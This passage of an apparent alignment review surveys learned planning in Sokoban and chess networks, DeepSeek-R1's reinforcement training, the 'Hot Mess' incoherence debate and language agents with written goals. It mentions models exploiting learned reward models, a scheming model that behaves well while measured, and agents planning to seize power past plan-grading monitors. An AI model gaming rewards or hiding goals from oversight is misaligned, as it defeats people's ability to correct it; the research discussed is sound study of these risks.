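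One commenter disputed the argument from compactness. He said that standard training favours small parameter values, which don't necessarily make for a short program. He added that if most of a large network's parameters were free, researchers should be able to shrink models like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but performance drops dramatically after a factor of about two. Another commenter replied that a factor of two is already a lot of freedom, and that the free directions may be combinations of parameters, which can't be removed by deleting individual parameters. The first commenter still ended up thinking learned search was more likely than he had before. But he thought the argument from subproblems applied only to recurrent networks, which run the same layers repeatedly, and not to transformers, the design behind current language models.

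### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, considered the proposal a useful baseline but doubted that the systems people care about will contain retargetable search. He thought this was a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with only weak arguments in its favour. He also argued that training selects strongly for efficient computation. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten or a million, but then the result depends mostly on which plans it generates, and retargeting the search may not change which ones it generates. MuZero's search likewise depends heavily on the moves its policy network proposes.

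The route-finding algorithm A* illustrates the disagreement. It repeatedly extends the route with the lowest value of g + h, where g is the number of steps so far and h is a heuristic, an estimate of the number still to go. Suppose a network has learned A* in the open five-by-five grid, starting from (1,1) with the mark always at (5,5), and its h is simply the distance to that corner. If someone then changes the stored goal to (2,4) but leaves h alone, g + h is 8 for the shortest route to every cell, so the heuristic gives no guidance. The search may visit all 24 other cells before reaching the goal. If h measured the distance to (2,4) instead, g + h would be 4 for just eight cells, including the start and the goal, and the search would not need to extend routes through any others.

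The waste is trivial with 25 cells, but it could make search useless in a problem with billions of possibilities. Shah therefore argued that people would have to replace the heuristic as well as the goal, and that powerful heuristics are likely to be very specialised. Wentworth answered that a program can generate heuristics from the goal. If it ignores the walls of a maze, it can easily compute the distance to any point and use this as h, so changing the goal changes h automatically. He also expects heuristics to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, a busy person does well to check the calendar first, whether planning a meeting or a vacation.

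Shah then distinguished two ways in which a network could contain search. If the whole network is one search with one goal, he saw no reason why training wouldn't fill it with shortcuts that work only for that goal. If the network instead contains a search subroutine that its other parts use, those parts determine what the subroutine searches for, so they would need redirecting too. Wentworth had the subroutine in mind. He would replace only the goal of the outermost search and let the system keep setting its own subproblems to reach the new goal.

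Shah asked why, if a fixed goal does no harm, training wouldn't already have fixed that outermost goal as "reward". Wentworth replied that the subroutine has to remain retargetable because the system keeps giving it new subproblems. Shah accepted that a network could work like this and saw no strong reason for the proposal to fail if it did, but he still expected real systems to be closely tuned to their training domains, with search in a minor role. They also disagreed about whether a person could be retargeted. Wentworth thinks that someone with full access to an adult's brain could basically retarget that adult's search, although the result would pursue its goal far more single-mindedly than a normal person does. Shah expects that this wouldn't work.

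Another commenter agreed with Shah, using the chess engine Stockfish as an example. If someone retargeted it to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, its heuristics for recognising winning moves would no longer help, and its tables of solved endgames would have to be recomputed. A defender of the proposal replied that a retargeted system might pursue its new goal inefficiently but well enough, unless it had to compete with unmodified systems. The debate resumed when reasoning models appeared, as the next section describes.

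### Plans inside a Sokoban player

The best evidence about learned planning comes from experiments with Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network in these experiments, called a DRC, learns by model-free reinforcement learning and has no built-in search. It is recurrent, so it carries its internal state from one move to the next. The most closely studied version has three layers and runs them three times before each move.

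In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. For each square of the board, the probes predicted whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and whether and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. They did far better than similar probes given only the board. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes abandoned one that turned out to be blocked.

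To test whether the network uses these plans, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. The agent normally takes the short one. They edited the activations so that the squares on the short route read as "never" and the first square of the long route read as the direction to take. An edit counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates, with the rates for random edits of similar size in brackets.

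| Layer edited | Long route for the agent | Long route for a box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (33.7%) | 56.2% (31.5%) |
| 2 | 90.1% (29.8%) | 72.7% (30.9%) |
| 3 | 98.8% (27.8%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

After Bush and colleagues' edits, the agent still solved the level but in a different way, so the edits changed its plan without changing its objective.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, made similar edits on harder levels. When they edited the planned direction of a box at a single square, the box's next push followed the edit in 49.3% of cases. When they stopped enforcing a bad plan, the network usually found a better one and followed it. This is some evidence that the network pursues the solution rather than executing a stored route.

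They also came closer than Bush and colleagues to changing an agent's goal. One of their probes predicted which target the agent would fill next, but editing the activations it read had the intended effect in only 4.6% of cases. That probe was the least accurate of the four they report, so it may have been reading the wrong activations, and the result doesn't show that the network lacks such a subgoal. At the time, they concluded with low confidence that the network does not search in the sense of generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. They found no representation of how good each plan was.

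Most of the same team later reached a different answer. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the plans to individual channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. A high number at a square in a "push right" channel means the network plans to push a box right from that square. Learned connections extend a path one square at a time. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it. When two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

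The researchers tested this account by altering the network's internal state. Removing the stored information from the 59 channels that hold plans lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. In one level, they made the numbers at a wall positive, and the network planned a route through it.

Another intervention tested how the network chooses between routes. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, so shorter solutions earned more. The team took a level with one route of 13 squares and one of 7, and wrote both into the network's state with only the last two squares of each missing. The network chose the longer route. When three squares were missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one. It therefore favours the plan it can finish building first. Because it builds paths at a steady rate, this is normally also the shortest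 plan, so watching it play would not reveal the difference. The result supports Turner's point that training can instil something that was only correlated with reward, even in a system that plans.

The team concludes that learned optimizers which act as agents exist. The network generates competing plans and selects among them, and its channel values resemble a value function because they spread information about good and bad outcomes along a path. But the network only partly fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, which requires an explicit objective. The channel values don't record how much reward a path would earn, and the preference for short paths comes from how the network builds plans rather than from any score. The team leaves identifying a network's goal to future work.

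### Look-ahead and its override in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela's network with its tree search switched off. The network is a transformer that handles each square of the board separately, so the researchers could trace information about a move to particular squares. They picked about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker network doesn't.

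For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered position in which a different move was best. They ran the network on both positions and copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original one. The effect was unusually large for the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Copying that square's activations at the tenth layer reduced the odds of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. For the most important of the other squares, the average reduction was equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%. A probe could also identify the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained copy of the network.

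These edits damaged the look-ahead but did not redirect it, and the researchers didn't test whether the network compares alternative lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers several lines, up to seven moves ahead, but that this varies greatly with the position.

A network can find the right move by looking ahead and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output didn't. Using Jenner and colleagues' methods, they found that look-ahead worked in these puzzles much as it does in solved ones. The correct solution involved sacrificing material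 in 87.3% of the puzzles, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play that gains influence in the last layers. To test this, they shifted the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. They also ran the search from Leela's training on the same positions. It put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so training would have rewarded the sacrifice if these positions had come up. Caution may have helped the network in ordinary games and carried over to positions where it was a mistake.

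The steering result is weaker evidence for an override than it first appears. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so pushing the network toward riskier moves helps even when no layer had found the correct one. But the finding that an earlier layer ranked the correct move first doesn't depend on the steering, and it shows that another learned influence can outweigh a learned look-ahead in the same decision.

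### Single steps of language models

Language models can also prepare for words they haven't yet written. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found signs of this in the rhymes of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) describes their result as evidence that the model's planning moves to the line break, before it writes the next line. The paper applied the copying method that Jenner and colleagues used on Leela to several open models. Google's Gemma-3-27B was the only one in which the activations at the line break influenced what came next.

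*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) examined a smaller choice, whether to write "a" or "an", which depends on the next word. In Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, changing features linked to planning affected whether the model wrote "an" when it should. In cases that called for "a", the effect was weaker and in the opposite direction. The largest model discussed, with 14 billion parameters, had many such features active, while small models seldom had any. These experiments concern which words a model is preparing to write, and none gave the model a different objective.

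### Results on the four tests

On the location test, researchers can find the plans but not a separate objective. The Sokoban network has channels that mark the target squares, and its weights start paths from those squares, but no single component specifies that boxes belong on targets. Leela's network has a value output that predicts who will win, but the network doesn't simply choose moves by it. In 97% of the overridden puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose.

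None of these experiments replaced the network's objective. The Sokoban network handles new arrangements of targets because their positions are part of its input, just as the mark's position is part of the mark-follower's input in the grid. Getting the network to push boxes onto another kind of square would test Wentworth's proposal. Mini and colleagues' edits to the cheese channels sent a maze network to new places, but probably by changing how it represented the cheese's location rather than by changing its target.

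The Sokoban network passes the search test within limits. Six extra steps of computation before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7%, but the rate declined slightly beyond 16 steps. The network also sometimes paces back and forth before a push it can't undo, which gives it time to improve its plan. Leela's network runs once per position, so it can't extend its internal look-ahead. Adding the external tree search recovers the overridden puzzles, but the search takes longer because the final layer favors safe moves.

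Both networks have trouble with the context test. Moving the Sokoban agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can switch it to a different plan for no apparent benefit, although this affects its route more than its goal. In Leela's network, a position that calls for a sacrifice can trigger a preference for safety strong enough to displace a winning move. That preference fits the definition of a shard fairly well, and it operates in a network that has already found the win by looking ahead.

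## Reasoning models that plan in text

The Sokoban and chess networks plan in their activations, so researchers need probes to find the plans. Reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to produce a chain of thought before they answer or act, do at least some of their planning in that text. The text often reads like a search, in which the model tries an approach, finds a mistake and tries another. The goal is usually written in the prompt, but the model learns its search habits in training, and those habits may also steer it toward other things.

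### Training on answers that a program can check

The Chinese company DeepSeek described such training in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started with a language model that had only learned to predict text and trained it by reinforcement learning alone, producing a model called R1-Zero. The company prompted the model to write its reasoning first and then its answer, each between its own markers. A program compared final answers to maths problems with the known answers, and ran code submitted for programming problems on a set of tests. The reward added a score for a correct answer to a score for using the markers properly, and did not grade the reasoning itself.

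DeepSeek's training method, called GRPO, samples 16 outputs for each question and compares them with one another. Output i has a reward rᵢ and an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update makes every token (a word or part of a word) in an output more probable if the output's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct. Each correct output then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so the update reinforces correct outputs more strongly when they are rare. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, no output is better than the rest, so the model learns nothing from the question.

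Because the advantage applies to the whole output, a correct answer also reinforces any dead ends that came before it. Training can still make checking more common, because checking makes success more likely. Suppose a model's first attempt is right 30% of the time. The model then checks it, rejecting 60% of wrong attempts and 10% of right ones, and after a rejection it tries once more with the same 30% chance. It rejects 45% of first attempts, so its final accuracy is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.3, or 40.5%, compared with 30% without the check. If the check rejected right and wrong attempts equally often, accuracy would stay at 30% and training would not favour checking.

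R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became common only after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as a strategy the model developed by itself. However, the company doubled the maximum output length at about step 8,200, and both accuracy and length jumped at that point, so the higher limit may explain part of the late change. The starting model mattered too. Two smaller models made no meaningful progress on AIME problems and tended to repeat themselves as their outputs grew longer. Their checks may have been too unreliable to help.

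DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for this stage because it had seen language models exploit them. The finished model, R1, went through further stages, and one of them did reward outputs that a learned model rated as helpful. In one such run, the helpfulness score kept rising while performance on programming contests fell, the pattern Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured. DeepSeek therefore used these rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps.

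### Tree search, and what replaced it

DeepSeek also tried to copy AlphaZero more directly. It had a language model divide its answers into steps and ran Monte Carlo tree search over them, guided by a learned value model. It then trained both models on the answers the search found. This worked badly at scale. A text can continue in far more ways than a chess game, and when DeepSeek limited the number of continuations at each node, the search could get stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. The value model guided every step, but it was hard to train a model to judge unfinished reasoning. The search could still improve answers when it used a value model trained beforehand, but DeepSeek couldn't reproduce AlphaZero's cycle of repeated improvement, in which better search trains a better network.

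Monte Carlo tree search may still work in training, despite one company's failure with it. *DeepSearch* (2025) brought it back to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems with checkable answers. The paper reports an average score of 62.95% on mathematical benchmarks, a record for models of that size at the time, with 5.7 times fewer hours of computing. But R1 reached its results without a programmed search, and its network does everything that AlphaZero's search code does.

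| Part of the search | AlphaZero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing candidates | Policy network, among legal moves | The language model |
| Scoring them | Value network, and the rules at finished games | The language model's written checks |
| Choosing what to try next | A fixed formula | The language model |
| Stopping | After a set number of simulations | The language model, up to a length limit |

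The program that compares R1's answers with an answer key runs only during training. On a new problem, R1 has no key, and the only evaluator in its chain of thought is its own learned checking. MuZero's search likewise contains no true results. R1's training is closer still to the case Turner had in mind, because it uses GRPO, a simplified version of PPO, which is one of the policy-gradient methods he named. The learned checks could therefore treat anything that reliably accompanied correct answers in training, such as a round-number result, as a sign of correctness.

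R1 has also learned to write more on harder problems. On a set of competition problems from 2024, it wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. It averaged 8,793 tokens and solved 61.8% of the problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of thought, averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. More independent attempts didn't close such a gap, since taking the most common of 64 answers on AIME problems raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

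Voting also raised R1's accuracy, from 79.8% to 86.7%. At least one of 64 attempts was correct on 90% of the problems, so a single chain of thought sometimes follows a wrong line of reasoning to the end when a new attempt would have found the solution. R1 does well on the search test for problems with a checkable answer, because it solves more of them with more attempts and because training that lengthened its reasoning also made it more accurate.

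### Ruthenis and Shah on redirecting the search

OpenAI's o-series, which introduced this kind of model in 2024, revived the argument over Wentworth's proposal to retarget a learned search. Shah had objected that search is less efficient than heuristics and that training selects strongly for efficiency. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, found this ironic in retrospect, because machine-learning researchers were now excited about systems that seemed to generate many lines of thought and discard most of them, which is about as inefficient as search can be. He added that the inefficiency argument had never applied to the search Wentworth described, which narrows the options by reasoning about constraints.

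Ruthenis also thought that people could easily redirect the new systems. He suggested that either the model would choose which lines of thought to discard, based on a target stated in the prompt, or an external program such as a theorem prover would. In either case, changing one compact element would retarget the search.

Shah stood by his statement. He had long expected the first powerful AI systems to be expensive to run, and thought it had been obvious that longer thinking would give better results. He saw "a world of difference" between a system that thinks longer and one with an explicitly represented goal that someone could replace. He seriously doubted that the first transformative AI systems would have such a goal, and was uncertain about later superintelligent ones. He agreed that a new prompt or evaluator would redirect near-future systems, but pointed out that a new prompt redirects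 any chatbot.

Shah said that if this continued to work all the way to superintelligence, he would conclude that alignment had turned out not to be a problem, an outcome he considers plausible. But when he discusses a plan like Wentworth's, he assumes there is some problem to solve, such as models scheming or exploiting systematic mistakes in human supervision. In those cases, a prompt might no longer be enough to redirect a system. Ruthenis didn't contest this and thought the discussion had moved away from their main disagreements.

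R1 shows why the two evaluators that Ruthenis mentions, a theorem prover and the model's own judgement, need separate treatment. A theorem prover is a compact program that scores candidates outside the model, and replacing it changes what the search selects, as in AlphaEvolve. The model's own judgement depends on the prompt and on what training has taught the model about good steps, and a new prompt leaves the effects of training unchanged. Replacing one maths problem with another is like moving the mark for the mark-follower in the grid, which goes to the new position without searching. A model's response to a new prompt therefore can't show that it has a goal-directed search inside it. A more informative experiment would state one goal in the prompt and add something else that training might have made attractive.

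### A useless key and a stated goal

Arghal and colleagues included a small experiment of this kind in their study of the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. At each step, the model received the whole grid as text, reasoned, and output one move. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, but a key that opened nothing sometimes drew the model off its route. Even so, 97.2% of its moves in grids with such a key were optimal.

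When a locked door blocked the way and the model needed the key, it succeeded in every run. In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one passed a useless key. The model picked up this key 67.3% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). The results without the key don't directly show how often the model would have taken that route anyway.

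Arghal and colleagues suggest that the goal in the prompt competes with associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games, which would fit shard theory well. But the prompt for these grids explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. In a grid without a door, these instructions may be a simpler explanation for part of the model's attraction to the key than anything it learned in training.

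The study had no condition without reasoning, so it can't show whether the chain of thought caused the detours, prevented more of them or made no difference. The researchers kept the model's reasoning effort at its low setting because it otherwise failed to finish on large, cluttered grids, even with 10,000 tokens. The next section compares reasoning and standard models that drift from their goals.

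In a harder version of the task, fog hid most of the grid until the agent came near. GPT-OSS-20B walked back and forth needlessly and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Setting its reasoning effort to high didn't fix this, and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, made the same kinds of mistake. The chains of thought dealt almost entirely with the next step and hardly ever with earlier moves. This is a poor result on the search test, but it may reflect a lack of skill at exploring rather than a weak goal.

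### Maps and plans before and after reasoning

Arghal and colleagues also looked for signs of the goal inside the model. They recorded activations just before the model began to reason and just after it finished, and trained probes to reconstruct the grid from them. Given a pair of coordinates, each probe classified the cell as the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A small neural network used as a probe classified about 70% of cells correctly. In a setting where it reached 75.7%, a linear probe reached only 39.1%.

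The recovered maps placed the agent and the goal within about two steps of their true positions on average, but showed few details of the walls. The maps' accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model reasoned.

The researchers checked the model's mistakes against these maps and found that, on average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness. But at every grid size, the model's moves fitted the real grid at least as well as the decoded one, so the model must have used information that the probe missed. A mistake that looks reasonable on the decoded map may therefore have some other cause.

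Another set of probes predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so that a probe couldn't use its earlier predictions to guess later moves. The best probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. For longer sequences, the probe did better before reasoning than after. Before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do so about 0.1% of the time, but a probe could beat that by learning common patterns, because routes often repeat the same move.

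Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the network's activity from the wider layout towards the next action. Alternatively, the longer plan may have moved into the text, which remains part of the model's input, so the activations no longer need to hold it. The probes can't distinguish these explanations. They also miss some information about the next move. After reasoning, the model assigns its chosen move a probability close to 1, but the best probe still gets that move wrong a third of the time.

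To find out which activations matter, the researchers ran the model on pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and copied activations from one run into the other. They tried three layers one at a time, and none of the 456 attempts changed the model's move. Copying all layers at once did change it, but only when they copied the activations at the tokens describing the grid or at the last token before the answer.

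Copying the activations from every layer at the grid tokens is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, and copying them at the last token comes close to supplying the answer, so neither isolates a goal. The maze network's cheese channels were much easier to edit, since changing one activation could redirect that network. GPT-OSS-20B easily passes the location and replacement tests if the objective is the goal square in the prompt, but these experiments found no compact representation of it inside the network. The researchers call the experiments preliminary, and the relevant information may be spread over many layers.

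### How consistent the errors are

A system that competently pursues the wrong target should fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether reasoning models fail like this. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between its average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around the average. Their measure is

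error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time and 1 if its answers vary but are correct on average.

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. All of these now lag well behind the strongest systems. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software problems graded by unit tests, and questions about a model's attitudes to matters such as its own survival. Across all the tasks, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

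Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as inconsistent as those of smaller models, or more so, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. They infer that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

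Difficulty is a confounder because models write more about hard questions and make more mistakes on them. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. This controls for differences in difficulty between questions, but *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that it leaves another explanation open. A long argument may be able to justify more of the answer choices than a short one can. That would be a property of the question, so we could learn little about the model from the result.

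The researchers' other experiment on length tests cause more directly. They raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer. Accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If writing more made errors less consistent, we would expect a larger budget to increase error-incoherence. A model may instead write more in a particular run because it is struggling. Hägele and colleagues think larger budgets help because they allow more backtracking and correction, but the companies don't publish how the budgets work.

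Averaging several attempts had a much stronger effect. With E independent attempts, variance falls to 1/E and bias stays the same. If bias² is 0.2 and variance is 0.6, error-incoherence is 75%. Averaging eight attempts cuts the variance to 0.075 and error-incoherence to 27%. The pattern held in tests with up to 32 attempts by o4-mini. The same model can therefore be part of an inconsistent system or a fairly consistent one, depending on how a program combines its outputs. If the bias comes from a wrong target, averaging would make the system pursue that target more reliably. An agent that acts in the world often can't use this method, because it can't undo its first attempt.

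### Whether inconsistent errors mean there is no goal

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI's failures on complex tasks are likely to be inconsistent rather than to reflect the pursuit of any stable goal. They expect failures more like industrial accidents, so they consider research on badly specified rewards relatively more important. The blogger RobertM replied in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that their measure of incoherence can't support this conclusion, because it depends only on the proportions of variance and bias in the error and ignores the error's size. An extremely capable system with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent, and a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as coherent.

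A calculation shows how far the measure can differ from the ordinary meaning of the word. Suppose a question has four options, A is correct, and each run is scored by squared error. Hägele and colleagues used this version and two others, with similar results.

| Answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| All four options equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
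| A in 70% of runs, B in 30% | 0.18 | 0.42 | 70% |
| A in 95% of runs, B in 5% | 0.005 | 0.095 | 95% |

In the last two rows, the models always make the same error when they are wrong, yet both score as less coherent than a model that guesses at random. The key-chaser from the grid has a definite target in every run, but it would be in the third row if A meant reaching the mark, B meant going to the key, and a key were in view in 30% of runs. The multiple-choice experiments also varied the example questions in the prompt from run to run, so if some examples triggered a different learned tendency, the measure would count its effect as variance. In the real experiments, the models could spread their probability over several answers, which makes the effect less extreme than in the table. The effect also doesn't explain the difference between long and short attempts, which were about equally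 accurate on average.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, conceded that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy, and the team revised it to clarify that the measure concerns only the share of error that comes from variance. Another author said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. Sohl-Dickstein defended the main argument, writing that if a model's errors are mostly variance, any unintended goal it pursues won't be consistent across copies of the model or over time, which is a much better position to be in. A deceptive schemer would consistently achieve an outcome that people don't want, so it would show up as bias. RobertM answered that a schemer would behave well while people were measuring it, and so would look friendly and incoherent.

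One commenter offered a better reason to take the measurements seriously. If AI systems become competent at pursuing goals in new situations before they reliably have the right goals, their failures should be consistent, because a competent system with the wrong goal usually knows the best way to pursue it. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence against this scenario, though the commenter called them extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI. Another commenter noted that acting at random is sometimes the best strategy, as in games where a predictable player loses.

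The choice of tasks limits the evidence further. Most of the questions had a correct answer that the model's training rewarded, and Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks involved no meaningful misspecification of the reward. A model with an unintended goal would usually have no reason to answer a physics question wrongly. The measure also scores each question separately, so it could miss a system that answers the same question differently on different days but still pushes towards the same outcome across many tasks. Detecting this would require comparing the outcomes its errors lead to.

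## Agents that take their goal from a prompt

A reasoning model's chain of thought ends when the model answers. To keep a model working on a longer task, developers put it inside a scaffold, a program that supplies a written goal, keeps a record of what has happened and calls the model repeatedly. Anyone with access to the program can read the goal and change it in seconds, so this design seems to meet the requirements of the aiming frame. But the written goal affects what the system does only through the trained model that reads it.

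### The scaffold's loop

An agent that manages a stock portfolio, like the ones in the experiments below, works roughly as follows.

1. The program combines the goal, a list of tools and the record of earlier steps into one long text and sends it to the model.
2. The model writes a short plan and requests a tool, such as a lookup of a company's carbon emissions.
3. The program runs the tool and adds the request and its result to the record.
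4. The program calls the model again with the longer record. After the model has made its trades, new prices arrive and the loop starts over.

Scaffolds differ in what they store. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) describes agents that keep files of sentences, which serve as their beliefs, desires and plans. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant has a written backstory that includes goals. The program records what the inhabitant observes, has the model rate each memory's importance, and feeds the important ones back to the model, which plans the next day. One inhabitant woke up with the goal of running in a local election, and by the end of the day everyone in town was talking about his chances.

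Extra model calls can be used to check an agent's plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest having a model like GPT-4 grade every plan for effectiveness and danger, and blocking the agent if a plan gets a failing grade. They also suggest running, say, ten copies of the underlying model and acting only when all ten recommend the same plan. Like averaging a model's answers, requiring agreement guards against mistakes that vary from copy to copy, but not against a misreading that all the copies learned in training.

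The model's action at step t can be written as

a_t = π(g, h_t)

where g is the text of the goal, h_t is the record so far and π is the trained policy. V-JEPA 2-AC has a line of code that compares predicted outcomes with the goal. A basic scaffold has no such line. The goal is one part of the policy's input, like the position of the mark for the mark-follower in the grid, and the record is another. If the two point in different directions, training determines which has more influence.

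### The case for goals in plain language

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that written goals avoid two common failures of reinforcement learning. The first is a badly specified reward. In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to flip the red brick over. With a language agent, they could have written that the red bricks should go on top of the blue ones, because a model like GPT-4 can distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it.

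The other failure is learning the wrong goal from a correct reward. Agents that learned to open chests with keys in levels with many chests and few keys kept collecting keys in levels that had far more than they needed. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect a language agent to collect only as many keys as it has chests to open, because the model understands what keys are for. But GPT-OSS-20B sometimes made detours to a useless key, so language agents don't always avoid this failure.

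Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that people can read a language agent's goals and plans, and so can detect and disable an agent that plans to seize power. They illustrate the possible effect on risk with an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who multiplies four probabilities, 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, to get a roughly 10% chance that people lose control of human-level AI with catastrophic results, if anyone builds it. They think language agents greatly reduce the first probability, that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, and the third, that power-seeking grows until it disempowers humanity. They think the second, that some systems meet inputs that trigger power-seeking, falls moderately. Dividing these three by 10, 2 and 10 lowers the estimate to about 0.05%, while more modest reductions give 1.9%. The arithmetic illustrates their judgement but isn't independent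 evidence for it. Kirk-Giannini has since stressed that the claim concerns loss of control, not deliberate misuse of AI by people.

Seth Herd (2024), in *Goals selected from learned knowledge*, argues more generally for letting a network learn about the world by any effective method, then choosing its goal from the concepts it has learned. He groups written goals for language agents with Wentworth's proposal to retarget a learned search and Byrnes's plan to set a concept's value by hand. He compares the approach to teaching an alien what "kindness" means. If the alien only sees examples, it may learn a different idea, such as charity. Teaching is easier if the alien already has the concept and the teacher can point to it, or can use words that the alien partly understands.

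Herd also expects the concepts to be good because a network that learns by prediction gets much more information from each example than it would from a reward. A reward is a single number, whereas the network can compare its whole prediction with what happened. He doesn't claim that this solves alignment, and the problems he sees are much the same as those Byrnes listed for his own plan. He therefore favours giving the agent the modest goal of doing what people mean and checking with them.

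### How training affects the reading of a goal

A commenter on Herd's essay doubted that stating a goal is enough, giving the example of a boy who knows that hitting his friends is bad because his mother told him so, but who cares only because he is attached to her. Herd replied that his approach would set a concept's value directly by editing the network's weights, which no parent can do with a child. That answer works for Byrnes's plan but not for a prompt, which doesn't edit weights. A language agent is like the boy in that its response to a stated goal depends on how training has taught it to treat instructions. Herd writes that such an agent will pursue its stated goals "as it (mis)understands them".

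The common sense that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on also comes from training, and it can generalise badly. They give the example of InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to answer harmless questions helpfully and which then explained how to steal without getting caught. So the model that interprets a written goal can have the same problem that the written goal was supposed to avoid.

They also consider a future model that develops its own goals and writes a plan for a Valentine's Day party that secretly serves those goals. They think this would be very difficult because the model has no information that its outputs control an agent. Its weights also don't change while the agent runs, so any long-term scheme would have to pass through the agent's memory, where people could read it. The argument about memory is still partly valid, but the models in many agents do have information about their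 role, because scaffolds often include it in the prompt. The prompts in the stock-trading experiments, for example, state that the model is a portfolio manager whose functions interface directly with the markets.

A reader of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's essay on the Alignment Forum asked how much of a person's real beliefs and desires text can capture. The model has to supply whatever the text leaves out, and it may do so differently than the person who wrote the goal would.

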